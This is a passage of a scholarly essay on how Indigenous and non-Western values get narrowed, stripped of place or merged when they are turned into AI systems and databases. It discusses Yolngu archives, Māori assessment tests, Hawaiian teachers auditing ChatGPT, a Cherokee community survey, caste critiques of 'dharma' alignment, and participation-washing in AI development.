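Narrowing happens when a rich term is reduced to one measurable behaviour. In ArGen, for example, the "dharma" score came to reward a chatbot for staying on the subject. Every specification narrows something, and a minimum floor area for hens is useful even though it covers only a small part of animal welfare. Narrowing does harm when the measure keeps the rich name, because people can then mistake a high score for evidence that the whole value is present.

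Translation can also separate knowledge from the place it belongs to. Verran (2006), in *Software for Educating Aboriginal Children about Place*, explains that Aboriginal traditions treat human existence as an outcome or expression of place. Even the judge who rejected the Aboriginal claim in Australia's first land rights case found it easier to say that the clan belonged to the land than that the land belonged to the clan. Older people usually teach younger ones by doing things with them in a place and talking about what they do there. A video watched at school can show a child where the waterhole is, but the child has not walked there with a grandmother, and the school may decide that the trip is no longer necessary.

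The last loss is the merging of distinct peoples or communities, as when image generators blend many artists' styles into one "Aboriginal art work". This can also happen in language. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (Chang, 2026) discusses Hakka, a minority language in Taiwan with several varieties, and cites a study of more than 880,000 texts in which AI-assisted rewriting kept the core content but reduced the variation in the writing and weakened the cues to the writers' identities. The study doesn't show that the same happens in Hakka. If it does, a model might replace a village's word for an aunt with the standard one, and a test that compared only the meaning of the original and rewritten sentences would miss the change. Schools might then print the standardised text, and developers might train the next model on it, giving that model less variation to learn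 from.

Chang does not consider all standardisation harmful, since shared conventions help with teaching. A common spelling can be worth having even if some villages must give up theirs.

### Why a Yolngu name doesn't fit in a database

Researchers in northern Australia encountered several of these losses in databases long before chatbots were common. In July 2003 Helen Verran, a philosopher of science, began a government-funded project with Michael Christie and Waymamba Gaykamangu of Charles Darwin University. The project was meant to develop databases that suited Aboriginal communities, who wanted digital archives for passing on threatened knowledge.

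A typical database describes each photograph, recording or text with metadata, which has separate fields for details such as author, topic and place. Christie's *Computer Databases and Aboriginal Knowledge* shows how such fields can hide connections in the knowledge of the Yolngu, a people of north-east Arnhem Land. A Yolngu person's name is often also the name of a place, a ceremonial object or a process. If a cataloguer enters a name only in the "person" field of a recording, someone who searches for it in the "place" field won't find the recording, and may never learn that the person and the place are connected.

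According to Christie, the skill of a Yolngu teacher, singer or painter lies in the connections they can make, and people look for words with many meanings because these enrich a performance. Christie compares a good database to the *garma*, a public ceremonial ground where groups from different lands perform together. Each group keeps its own language, songs and history, and together they produce an understanding of the present situation. They work out which connections matter while they are there. In a database with fixed fields, a programmer has already made part of that decision, perhaps years earlier and without knowing it.

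The categories can mislead outsiders as well. Things that fit no field tend to be left out, and researchers pay more attention to dancing in a ceremony than to stories told by a fire. Someone who studied only the finished database might conclude that Yolngu people teach mainly through ceremonies, when the database mainly shows what researchers chose to record. Godbold's *User-centred design vs. “good” database design principles* describes a related conflict between clan customs and the usual rules of good database design, which a team encountered in 2006–07 while redesigning a store of Aboriginal clan knowledge.

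Christie proposes starting with a single field that the owners of the material fill in. The designer asks them what words they would use to look for a recording, rather than what kind of thing it is. This idea developed into TAMI, which stands for texts, audio, movies and images. According to Charles Darwin University, these four file types are the only categories built into the design. A user can drag in a photograph without describing it and find it again by flicking through small pictures, so people with little or no literacy could use TAMI. Others can click on words in a list that mixes English with local languages, and can put items into folders that they label and rearrange. A search for a name would bring up the person, the place and the object together, and the grandmother preparing a lesson would decide which of them to show.

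Niiwin, the database from British Columbia, lets a community design its own tables, whereas TAMI would have had no tables. This would have made large collections hard to search, because without separate fields, a search for a common word returns everything that mentions it. TAMI's designers assumed small collections whose users roughly know what they are looking for. Users can easily flick through 200 photographs, but not 20,000. Christie accepts that the best database for Indigenous owners might frustrate Western scientists. In 2006 Verran described TAMI as only a proof of concept that still needed money, so TAMI provides no evidence about whether children learn more with such a tool.

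The opposite approach is to state more connections rather than use fewer categories. In *Exploring the applicability of the Semantic Web*, Corn and Patrick examine files that describe relationships between items in a form a computer can process. Such a file could record that a person and a place share a name, so that a search for either finds both. But somebody has to enter each relationship beforehand, and Christie wanted people to choose among them at the time of use.

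A language model has no fields to fill in, and if its training text connected a Yolngu name with a person, a place and an object, the model could connect them too. This would solve the search problem, but the model would also select which connection to mention, a choice that people with a stake in the answer make together on the *garma* ground.

### Can a worldview be carried over at all?

At a workshop in Darwin, women from the local Larrakia community talked about putting their elders' knowledge into a database. A non-Indigenous researcher objected that Indigenous knowledge lives in country and in doing things together there, "not in computers". Verran reports that many people, Indigenous and non-Indigenous, feel the same, and some think digital copies get in the way of learning.

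If knowledge is something people do together in a place, a recording contains none of it, however long or clear the recording is. This is a stronger claim than that recordings leave things out. Carlson and Worrell reach a similar conclusion about the AI Elder, saying that some things "just don't translate". On this view, careful engineering cannot carry the worldview across, because the engineers are working with recordings rather than the shared activity.

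The Larrakia women replied that this was all very well, but their elders were getting very old and the teenagers weren't interested in learning from them. They wanted to preserve "some of the knowledge" before the old people died, and they didn't say that the database would replace being in country.

Christie agrees with the researcher that a database holds information and no knowledge, but thinks a teacher can still use a recording as they would a map or a book, with the knowledge coming from the teaching. In answers published by Charles Darwin University, Verran likewise calls databasing a way of doing "outside" collective memory. A recording made in one setting can help people remember something in another, so they need to agree on protocols for making it. Verran also noticed that assembling a digital collection often gave children more chances to visit places and hear their stories, because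 old and young had to work on it together.

Verran suggests, more boldly, that the mismatch itself could help children learn. A computer sorts things into types of file, while a Yolngu learner works with *gurrutu* (kin), *yirralka* (ancestral sites) and *djalkiri* (the footsteps of the Ancestors). A child who has to pick a few files to represent a place must justify the choice, and so learns something about how people come to know a place. Verran doesn't want a seamless translation because it would hide this mismatch.

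The evidence for this comes from research about twenty years earlier with around 250 children in Nigeria and Australia. Verran asked them, for example, whether the amount of water changed when somebody poured it from one glass into two containers. In Verran's account, English speakers start quantifying by seeing separate things or a continuous substance, whereas Yoruba speakers start with the kind of matter. Bilingual children did better than the other groups, and about 15 per cent of them were keen to explain how they switched between the two ways of thinking. But the bilingual children attended a university's campus school, while the children who spoke only Yoruba lived in villages, so schooling and family background could account for much of the difference. Growing up with two languages is also very different from sorting photographs, so the study offers only an analogy.

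A better argument for partial translation comes from Verran's account of workshops where Yolngu people showed scientists how they manage land with fire. Verran writes that Yolngu people routinely separate the question of what to do from that of which representation of reality is true. A clan leader and an ecologist could therefore agree to burn a hillside on a particular morning while disagreeing about what the hillside is. Specifications are also mostly about what to do, so people can often agree on a specification without sharing an ontology.

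This only works if the clan can say when a burn has gone wrong and have it stopped. If the ecologist alone decides which parts of the practice to keep, they may keep the fire and drop the obligations that governed it. What has been left out also matters. A fire map without the songs may still be useful to people who know the songs, but an AI Elder without accountability lacks what makes someone an Elder. In that case, the strong claim seems right.

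### Five tests for a museum chatbot

Two of Hirini Moko Mead's five tests, on tapu and mauri, have already served as sources of technical requirements, but all five together can also reveal what a plan overlooks. Suppose a New Zealand museum wants a chatbot that answers visitors' questions in the voices of local elders. The developer would train it on old interviews, and some of the speakers have died. These are findings that Māori assessors might reach:

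| Test | What it asks | What the assessors might find |
|---|---|---|
| Tapu | Does the plan breach a sacred restriction? | The dead have a high tapu status, and the dataset mixes their voices with those of the living |
| Mauri | Does it damage or strengthen the life force of people and places? | Young people could hear their own dialect, but might visit living elders less |
| Take-utu-ea | After a breach (*take*), what response (*utu*) would restore balance (*ea*)? | The museum should separate the recordings, ask each family, and leave out any voice that a family withholds |
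| Precedent | Does a traditional story or past event offer guidance? | Tāne brought three baskets of knowledge from the heavens, one of them harmful, so some knowledge may need more care |
| Principles | Does it respect kinship, hospitality, people's standing (*mana*) and what is right (*tika*)? | Invented sentences in a dead woman's voice could harm her *mana* |

The third test applies here because the first two found a likely problem. Karaitiana Taiuru has raised a similar objection to facial recognition databases, which store images of the living and the dead together. After these findings, the museum might build a search tool that plays original excerpts, with each family's permission, instead of generating speech. A standard evaluation would have counted how many of the chatbot's answers were correct, and the chatbot could have scored well despite these problems.

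The tests are good at finding breaches and lost authority but less suited to finding narrowing, because they check whether a proposal is acceptable and don't compare it with the vision behind it. If the community had hoped to hear its dialect spoken at home again, the search tool could pass all five tests without helping to make that happen.

The results also depend on who applies the tests. Mead says the tests produce a position rather than the definitive one, so two subtribes could disagree about the same chatbot. The museum's own staff could quickly fill in the table and announce that the project had passed. If a developer in Australia applied the tests to Yolngu recordings because the tests were already written down, the developer would be merging distinct peoples.

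### Auditing with teachers in Hawaiʻi

When ChatGPT described Captain James Cook's relationship with Hawaiʻi, it wrote that Hawaiians welcomed him at first, that tensions grew, and that his visit ended "tragically" with his death in 1779. It left out his attempt to kidnap Kalaniʻōpuʻu, the ruling chief of Hawaiʻi island, and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Hawaiians. A fact-checker checking the answer line by line would find little to correct apart from the word "tragically".

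*Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why teachers need better ways to audit AI, or systematically check its output for harm. The researchers held four workshops with 22 public school educators on Oʻahu. The educators discussed how they used generative AI and where it had misrepresented Hawaiian culture, then designed tools to help them catch such problems.

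The educators' designs prioritized identifying the sources behind an answer, showing whether it reflects Western narratives or the experiences of Kanaka (Native Hawaiians), and flagging problematic passages. General auditing tools have similar features, but the educators also wanted to trace the genealogy of a source, because genealogy is central to Hawaiian culture. An ordinary citation tool might only link a story to a web page. A genealogy would also record who told the story to the page's writer, and who had told that person. This could reveal that a story had lost its connection to a family or a valley, or that three apparently independent pages all copied one missionary's account.

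Such a tool would work best with a system that retrieves documents before it answers, since a language model alone can't trace its sources. The tool would also need genealogies that somebody had already written down.

Zhao and colleagues argue that communities should audit together instead of leaving the task to one teacher. Teachers have little time, and many lack the training to do it alone. People also can't notice the absence of a story they have never heard. A teacher who had learned only the schoolbook version of Cook's visit might approve ChatGPT's answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask designers to settle who should take part in an audit, how its tools can reflect the community's values, and what it should achieve. Besides correcting a model, an audit could teach pupils to question what they read, much as Verran hoped children would learn by justifying their choice of pictures.

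The proposed labels could themselves cause a loss, because a single "Kanaka" category would hide differences among Hawaiians, such as the regional vocabulary that the makers of Hua Kiʻi found. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their findings come from a select group on Oʻahu and may not apply elsewhere. An audit of answers also can't detect much that happens outside them. Even if the answer about Cook were complete and correctly sourced, a class might read it indoors instead of going with their teacher to the bay where he died.

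### Asking people whether they recognise their vision

Translators sometimes check a text by asking another person to translate it back. Designers could use a similar check to detect whether a system has narrowed a value. They would show people only what the system requires or rewards, without naming the value, and ask what those requirements or rewards are for. Hindu readers who saw ArGen's scoring rules without the word "dharma" would probably say that the rules keep a medical chatbot on topic, and this answer would show the designers how much of dharma the rules preserve.

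Removing names and decoration matters because they are the easiest things to recognise. An assistant with a Hawaiian greeting and a picture of kalo could look Hawaiian to everyone while working exactly like any other assistant.

People could also compare finished systems. Suppose 20 people who took part in a visioning workshop each try four assistants with the same name and appearance, only one of which follows their vision. If they all guessed, about five would pick the right one. If 14 did, something in the assistant's behaviour would have to be recognisable. If only six did, the vision might have been lost, or the other three assistants might behave similarly. The designers would have to talk to the participants to find out which.

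Sometimes recognition fails before anyone builds anything, as with the herding drone that researchers proposed in Namibia.

Chang's work on Hakka suggests that dialect words, kinship terms, forms of politeness and ways of telling a story can disappear from a model's writing while the facts stay correct. A tester could compare the model's writing with texts by Hakka speakers and count how many of these features remain. Factual tests are a poor substitute, because in experiments Chang cites, web search raised models' scores on cultural facts, but people did not judge the models to be more familiar with the culture, and search could make answers seem more stereotyped. Chang also predicts that communities with real authority over evaluation and correction will find and repair more of the culturally serious errors, though nobody has tested this yet.

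People can recognise their vision in a system and still not want the system. A man might recognise his late mother's way of speaking in the museum's chatbot and be appalled. Participants may also say yes out of politeness, particularly if they like the researchers or hope for another project. A one-afternoon comparison can't show slow changes. If pupils gradually stop asking elders for help because the assistant is quicker, the elders will have lost some of their role after five years, even though the assistant will still be just as recognisable.

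### A right to stop

People don't always have to explain a loss in terms an engineer can use. A community with the right to stop a project can act on an objection that nobody knows how to turn into a requirement.

Members of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians raised several such objections in a survey at the Kituwah Celebration on 6 June 2026. *Should AI be used with the Cherokee language?* (Davin, Dornburg and Francis, 2026) reports the responses of 91 people, including elders, Cherokee speakers and learners. Opponents of using generative AI to teach Cherokee outnumbered supporters by four to one. The most common written concern was the environmental cost of data centres. Others feared that AI would distort the language, or that outside companies would take what people typed in and sell it back by subscription. One respondent called it "rude to use AI when real, human speakers exist".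 A developer could address some of these concerns with a smaller or more accurate model, but greater accuracy wouldn't resolve the last one.

Some respondents disagreed with a complete refusal. One suggested that the tribe train its own model and run it on its own servers. Another thought AI could help people with communication impairments speak, and would give learners more Cherokee to read and practise with. A narrower refusal could respect some of these wishes. For instance, the tribe could keep AI out of the classroom but still allow speech aids for people who can't talk without them.

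The survey was not a decision by the tribe. Its respondents were people at a festival, not a random sample of the tribe, and Davin and colleagues say that the choice belongs to the community and invite more people to share their views. But the survey shows why a project should treat refusal as a possible result of design work rather than as a failure to recruit users. If a funder pays only when software is delivered, the team has a strong reason to keep persuading people. A funder could instead pay for the consultation and accept a report that recommends building nothing.

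The right to stop a system already in use needs practical support. The agreement should specify who can stop the system, let them do so without proving a fault, and set out what will then happen to the recordings and the model. It should also protect the alternative to the system. A school that has replaced its Cherokee-speaking assistant with an app can't easily give up the app, so the tribe might insist that the school keep the assistant's post for as long as it uses the app.

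Even a well-supported right to stop a system has weaknesses as a way of detecting loss. Designers don't learn what was wrong with a system just because it was stopped, and a vote against AI because of its electricity use isn't evidence about the quality of its Cherokee. Somebody also has to notice the loss first, and learners who have heard only the machine's Cherokee would have little reason to object to it. The tribe could ask people who learned the language from their elders to review the system every year, but it would have to start while enough of these speakers are still alive.

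## Who speaks for a tradition, and who gains when its ideas are used?

At the Kituwah Celebration, far more respondents opposed using AI to teach Cherokee than supported it. A developer could still have found a Cherokee partner, translated that partner's vision faithfully, and built something most respondents didn't want. Religions and philosophies carry the same risk, because the people who explain their ethics to engineers are rarely the people who have suffered under them.

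### Whose dharma?

Varshney proposed that communities train their own moral modules, and took from Hindu thought the idea that right conduct varies with a person's position and circumstances. He also reports the main objection, which is that Hindu society has oppressed Dalits, whom the caste system placed below every other group, and Adivasis, India's tribal peoples. Its older texts include patriarchal codes such as the *Manusmṛti*. Critics add that nostalgic liberals' accounts of a tolerant Hinduism do a disservice to social justice. Varshney concedes that his own account could be similarly idealized, and says his Hinduism is "stuck around 1970", when his parents left India.

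Geetha (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge, Unthinking the Brahminical*, puts the objection more strongly, drawing on Dalit feminist thought and B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit jurist who led the drafting of India's constitution. Ambedkar wrote that Hindus, like followers of other religions, believe God created human beings, but give more importance to a further belief that God made different people from different parts of the divine body. Birth then fixes a person's occupation, rank and possible spouses, and no individual can rise out of the group. Geetha argues that people who decolonise India without dismantling this order will reproduce caste while using the language of liberation. Geetha calls the dismantling "debrahminisation", after the Brahmins, the priestly caste at the top.

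This affects the design because Varshney lists a person's station among the things that decide their particular duties. The *Bhagavad Gītā*'s advice to keep to one's own duty is harmless when it stops Madan's medical chatbot from recommending phone plans. But if a young woman whose caste has traditionally cleaned latrines asked a careers assistant whether to apply to medical school, the same advice would lead it to tell her to clean latrines instead.

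Varshney told the story of Ekalavya, the forest boy who loses his thumb, as a warning about technology that communities can't afford. An Adivasi reader might instead see a warning about Droṇa, the teacher who turned the boy away. Droṇa served the royal family, so a model that learned particular duties from the epics could produce the answer that he was right to refuse.

In reply, Varshney quotes a writer who thinks people can now separate caste and gender hierarchy from Hinduism and rediscover it as a plural and compassionate tradition. On this view, rejecting all of Hinduism would discard the good with the bad. Varshney also notes that Hindu scriptures have many critical readers, including Ambedkar. In a footnote, he cites the historian Nicholas Dirks, who argues that a rigid caste system is a colonial construction.

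The footnote is his weakest support. Geetha also cites Dirks and accepts that colonial rule made caste more rigid. But she maintains that the hierarchy is centuries older and that the British governed through existing caste elites. Kumar (2025), in *Indigeneity, caste, tribe and the limitations of decolonial thought*, uses Adivasi oral narratives to argue that the sorting of people into castes and tribes owes more to Brahmanical than to colonial thought. Some Dalit intellectuals credit colonial rule with what limited freedom they gained, so for them a machine that recovers precolonial morality isn't obviously an improvement.

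Varshney's claim that caste can be separated from the tradition is more persuasive, and his design allows for this, since Dalit communities could publish their own modules. But a caste association could publish one too, and would find material more easily, because the Sanskrit epics are available in many editions, while somebody would first have to record much of what Adivasi elders know, with their consent. Designers could add a common duty, which no module may override, not to make anyone's duties depend on caste, and give Dalit and Adivasi reviewers the power to enforce it.

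Hindutva, the ideology of Hindu nationalists, equates being Indian with being Hindu. *India's Conservative Revolution* describes a government campaign to "decolonize the Indian mind", which has brought ancient Hindu science and philosophy into schools and universities. Hindutva's supporters borrow from postcolonial and decolonial scholars. Varshney calls this borrowing a perversion of decolonial theory and presents his own work as its antithesis. Menon, in *Debunking Hindutva appropriation of decolonial thought*, argues that Hindutva is not decolonial, because its writers read the theory selectively and ignore anti-caste scholarship. Kafila's *The hopeless quest for a pure incorruptible knowledge* (2025) discusses the related insinuation that decolonial scholars were secretly right-wing all along.

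Misusing a theory doesn't refute it. But a buyer could learn little from the label "decolonial" about how a model treats Muslims or Dalits, and would have to test that separately.

### Ubuntu and conformity

The southern African ethic of Ubuntu has its own critics. In "The end of ubuntu", Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi argued that political elites use the term to narrow debate about how best to live, and that its ideals suited only a pre-modern age. Metz (2014) replied in "Just the beginning for ubuntu". Other critics complain that the idea is too vague to guide anyone, or that it sacrifices individuals to the group.

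Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher in South Africa, has answered the charge of vagueness with a principle. On his interpretation, people act rightly when they honour one another's capacity to relate by identifying with each other (sharing a way of life) and by showing solidarity (caring how each other's lives go). A person's dignity rests on this capacity, so a dissenter has as much dignity as anyone else.

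Suppose an AI system moderates a clinic's online forum, and a patient writes angrily that the nurses ignored her for six hours. A system that rewards consensus, as in Madan's sketch of an Ubuntu moderator, might hide her post. On Metz's interpretation, the problem is the nurses' lack of solidarity, and the post should stay up so that somebody can deal with that problem.

This answers the charge of conformity well, but only for Metz's version. An engineer who reads "follows Ubuntu" in a specification still can't tell which version the client wants. A better definition also can't stop politicians from misusing the word. A government could order a moderation system that "protects community" and then treat strikes as a threat to the community. To prevent that, people who might strike would need a say in what the system treats as harm.

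The worry about idealisation also applies to AI research. Amugongo and colleagues call earlier treatments of Ubuntu and trust in the AI literature "somewhat superficial". Yet they too describe African communities as communal and collectivist, in contrast to Western individualism and competition. This contrast overlooks the competition in Lagos and the strong communal ties in many European villages.

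### One name for many traditions

Essentialism is the assumption that everyone in a broad category, such as Africa or the West, shares the same nature. Amugongo and colleagues draw a general contrast between those two, but their own survey of communitarian thought is evidence against it. The survey includes Confucian benevolence, the Russian idea of *sobornost* (togetherness), Indigenous reciprocity in Latin America, and two American philosophers, Michael Sandel and Michael Walzer. They anticipate this objection and argue that African communitarianism is unique in combining solidarity with individual dignity. That claim is narrower, and philosophers could check it against the other traditions.

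"Eastern values" is an even less useful category. According to Varshney, outsiders gave the name Hinduism to a varied collection of moral philosophies. The *mīmāṃsā* school started from duties, *nyāya* from consequences and *vaiśeṣika* from character, and they argued vigorously with one another. Buddhists, Jains and the sceptical Cārvāka school rejected the Vedas, the oldest scriptures. A designer of one "Hindu" module would have to take sides in these arguments or ignore them. Varshney's own contrast with the West also describes only a tendency. He acknowledges in a footnote that some colonised traditions look for universal principles, and that some Western philosophers, such as Bernard Williams, do not.

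The term "Indigenous AI" could make distinct traditions seem like one in the same way. The 2020 position paper from Hawaiʻi guards against this by deliberately mixing voices and including a guideline on locality, but a user can undo these precautions by asking a chatbot for "the Indigenous view".

A single "Indigenous" module could give bad advice about communities whose rules differ from the majority's. Suppose 60 communities let anyone film a certain kind of dance and 40 forbid it. A module trained on all 100 might learn that filming is usually fine, and so be wrong about the 40. A system that first identified which community the dance belonged to could give the right advice about all 100, provided each community had chosen to share its rule.

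National averages have a similar weakness. They can show real differences between countries and still be a poor guide to an individual user. In Ge and colleagues' survey of what people want from AI, even where groups differed most, two-thirds of the variation was among people in the same group, although some of that variation is noise in survey answers. In Haslett and colleagues' moral survey, the Chinese average fit Chinese individuals no better than American ones.

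Broad labels such as "Indigenous" are useful when peoples have concerns in common. CityNews reports that First Nations differ on AI's role in preserving language and culture but share concerns about data sovereignty, data centres and cultural appropriation. A village of 200 people can't bargain with a cloud company or a national government, but a coalition of peoples might. The label therefore makes sense in a law on consent, though it is too broad for deciding how a chatbot should greet an elder.

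### If decolonisation means land

Even a vision that comes from the right people can mainly benefit someone else. Tuck and Yang (2012), an Indigenous scholar and a settler scholar, wrote about education in the United States in *Decolonization is not a metaphor*. They had noticed that colleagues called for "decolonized" schools, methods and even student thinking, often without mentioning Indigenous peoples. For Tuck and Yang, decolonisation means giving back Indigenous land and life.

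Tuck and Yang start from a difference between kinds of colonialism. In some colonies, the colonisers carry off goods, minerals and people to enrich a distant home country. In a settler state such as the United States, they come to stay, so they need the land most of all. They turn it into property, which requires removing the people who live there and breaking those people's relationships with the land. Tuck and Yang hold that this violence continues with each day of occupation. A new curriculum or vocabulary leaves the occupation in place, so they argue that decolonisation in such a state must involve returning "all of the land, and not just symbolically".

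Tuck and Yang use the term "moves to innocence" for gestures that relieve settlers' guilt without requiring them to give anything up. Including Indigenous people can be part of such a move when it makes their demands easier to absorb.

A company whose data centre stands on land taken from an Indigenous people might hire an adviser, add "relationality" and "reciprocity" to its AI principles, and train its chatbot to acknowledge the land's first owners. It would still own the site, the machines, the model and the profits, and nobody outside the company could veto its next product. Tuck and Yang would call this new language a "move to innocence". An outsider could check a real company by listing who owned its site, machines, model and profits before and after it adopted such language.

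Varshney's decolonial alignment isn't decolonisation by this definition either, because it changes a model's values and returns no land. He uses the word more broadly, to include undoing domination over knowledge. Tuck and Yang expect decolonisation to take different forms in different places. Their argument applies less directly to India, which the British left in 1947, than to Canada or Australia.

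Smaller projects may still be worthwhile. Tuck and Yang allow that other work for justice may be important, but they object to calling it decolonisation. A Māori speech recogniser is useful to a child whether or not anyone returns the land her family lost. A design team can't return that land, but it can describe its work as language technology and avoid implying that it has made up for larger wrongs.

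### A partnership and its terms

The case for partnership is that Indigenous makers often lack computers, customers and money, and large companies have all three. Shani Gwin's first plan, for example, stalled over the cost of data. Under a deal announced in May 2026, Telus tests her writing tool, wâsikan kisewâtisiwin, and hosts it on a supercomputer in Canada. Gwin called the deal a significant validation of what her company had made.

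Telus gets a tool for its staff, and Gwin's company gets thousands of testers. iPhone in Canada reports that the employees' use helps make the tool more accurate. Whoever owns the employees' corrections could use them to train a competing product. Telus has its own generative AI platform, Fuel iX, which it used alongside Gwin's tool at a workshop in 2025, according to TELUS's *AI that works for everyone*. CityNews's account of the deal gives no price and does not say who owns the corrections. These terms would show who gains from the partnership much better than the tool's purpose does.

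Gwin was a member of Telus's Indigenous Advisory Council by 2025. This may have helped each side trust the other, but it could also make it harder for an adviser to criticise a company that her own business depends on. That is a reason for such councils to include members with no commercial ties. According to TELUS's *Incorporating Indigenous intelligence*, the council did challenge Telus to consider what generative AI might do to Indigenous art and culture, and Telus responded with a public commitment.

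TELUS (2025) announced a second agreement, under which it would supply computing to Indigenomics, which is developing a platform to measure and increase Indigenous economic activity. TELUS still owns the machines. The Woodland Cree First Nation's stake in a planned data centre goes further, because it gives the nation majority ownership of the infrastructure. A partnership can therefore change ownership if the contract provides for it, but hosting and testing alone don't.

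### When participation changes a decision

Companies and governments often consult communities without offering them ownership. As a caution, *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes how British officials in Africa in the 1920s ruled through local chiefs and traditional authority, and used this appearance of participation to make colonial rule look legitimate. Geetha describes similar British alliances with caste elites in India. An organisation that chooses a community's representatives can influence what the community appears to want.

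Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call the modern version "participation-washing". They point out that people already take part in machine learning as unpaid workers, for example when they label photographs to prove to a website that they are human. Others take part through consultation, perhaps in a single workshop whose organisers may ignore what they say. They contrast both with "participation as justice", their term for long partnerships that benefit everyone involved. They doubt that such partnerships suit companies that want to sell one product everywhere, since each new place needs new relationships and a budget to maintain them.

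A community can set a project's agenda without controlling who benefits from the results. Birhane and colleagues describe the Masakhane community, in which more than 400 people from over 20 countries worked on machine translation for African languages. They voted on public agendas, moved freely between roles and produced 46 translation benchmarks. But a company with more computing power could use their shared data to build a profitable product and give nothing back. Te Hiku, by contrast, refused to give up Māori control of its recordings. Birhane and colleagues count this kind of refusal as a form of participation.

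Newer evidence suggests that commercial developers seldom give up control. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, reviewed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations. Of these organisations, 26 recommended involving outsiders in order to share decision-making power. The researchers then surveyed 130 people who develop AI:

| Question | Share of respondents |
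|---|---|
| Involved outsiders to understand their needs | 58% |
| Involved outsiders to give affected people agency | 11% |
| Said their system affects people who don't use it | 32% |
| Involved such people | 11% |
| Said their system affects the general public | 28% |
| Involved the general public | 4% |

The researchers interviewed ten developers, none of whom had set a system's objectives together with users or other affected people. Most said that managers or clients set the objectives and that outsiders came in later to test a prototype. One said that management would act on a risk to vulnerable people "when it's bad press". Most survey respondents came from an online recruitment platform, so the survey's percentages may not hold for the whole industry. The interviewees had volunteered and seemed unusually sympathetic to participation, which makes their accounts more worrying.

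Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, found a different pattern in 131 participatory AI projects. People helped define the problem in 85 projects and took part in governance in 72, but helped train the model in only 16 and develop it in 9. The two studies are compatible, because Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for outsiders to influence decisions. The collection also favours projects that are easy to find in English or German, and half its projects are in North America or Europe. It shows that early participation is feasible, but not how common it is.

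A community that decides what a model is for and can stop its release may have more power than one whose members label data every day, so a project has not necessarily failed if few people other than engineers help train the model. But a project can invite people to define the problem and then let engineers make the choices that matter, such as which recordings to leave out or what to reward the model for. To find out how much power a community had, someone would have to trace its requests through to the finished system.

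Existing governance frameworks rarely bind developers to act on what communities tell them, so *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger. For Gwin's tool, an entry might record that an elder asked for a teaching to be left out, who decided, which version changed, and what the company paid for the advice. A later auditor could compare the requests that Telus or the company accepted with those they rejected. If they accepted only changes of wording and rejected every request that cost money, the people consulted would have had little power. Keeping this record would add work to participatory projects, many of which already depend on training, facilitation, language translation and sustained pay, according to *The urban right to AI* (2026).

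A ledger would still miss people the organisers never invited. Birhane and colleagues warn that these are typically the worst-off, such as people who can't read well, have no spare time or don't know the right people. A Dalit woman might be missing from a consultation on Hindu ethics even if the organisers acted on every request they heard. The ledger would be more useful if it also listed the groups the organisers had not approached and let those groups add their own entries.
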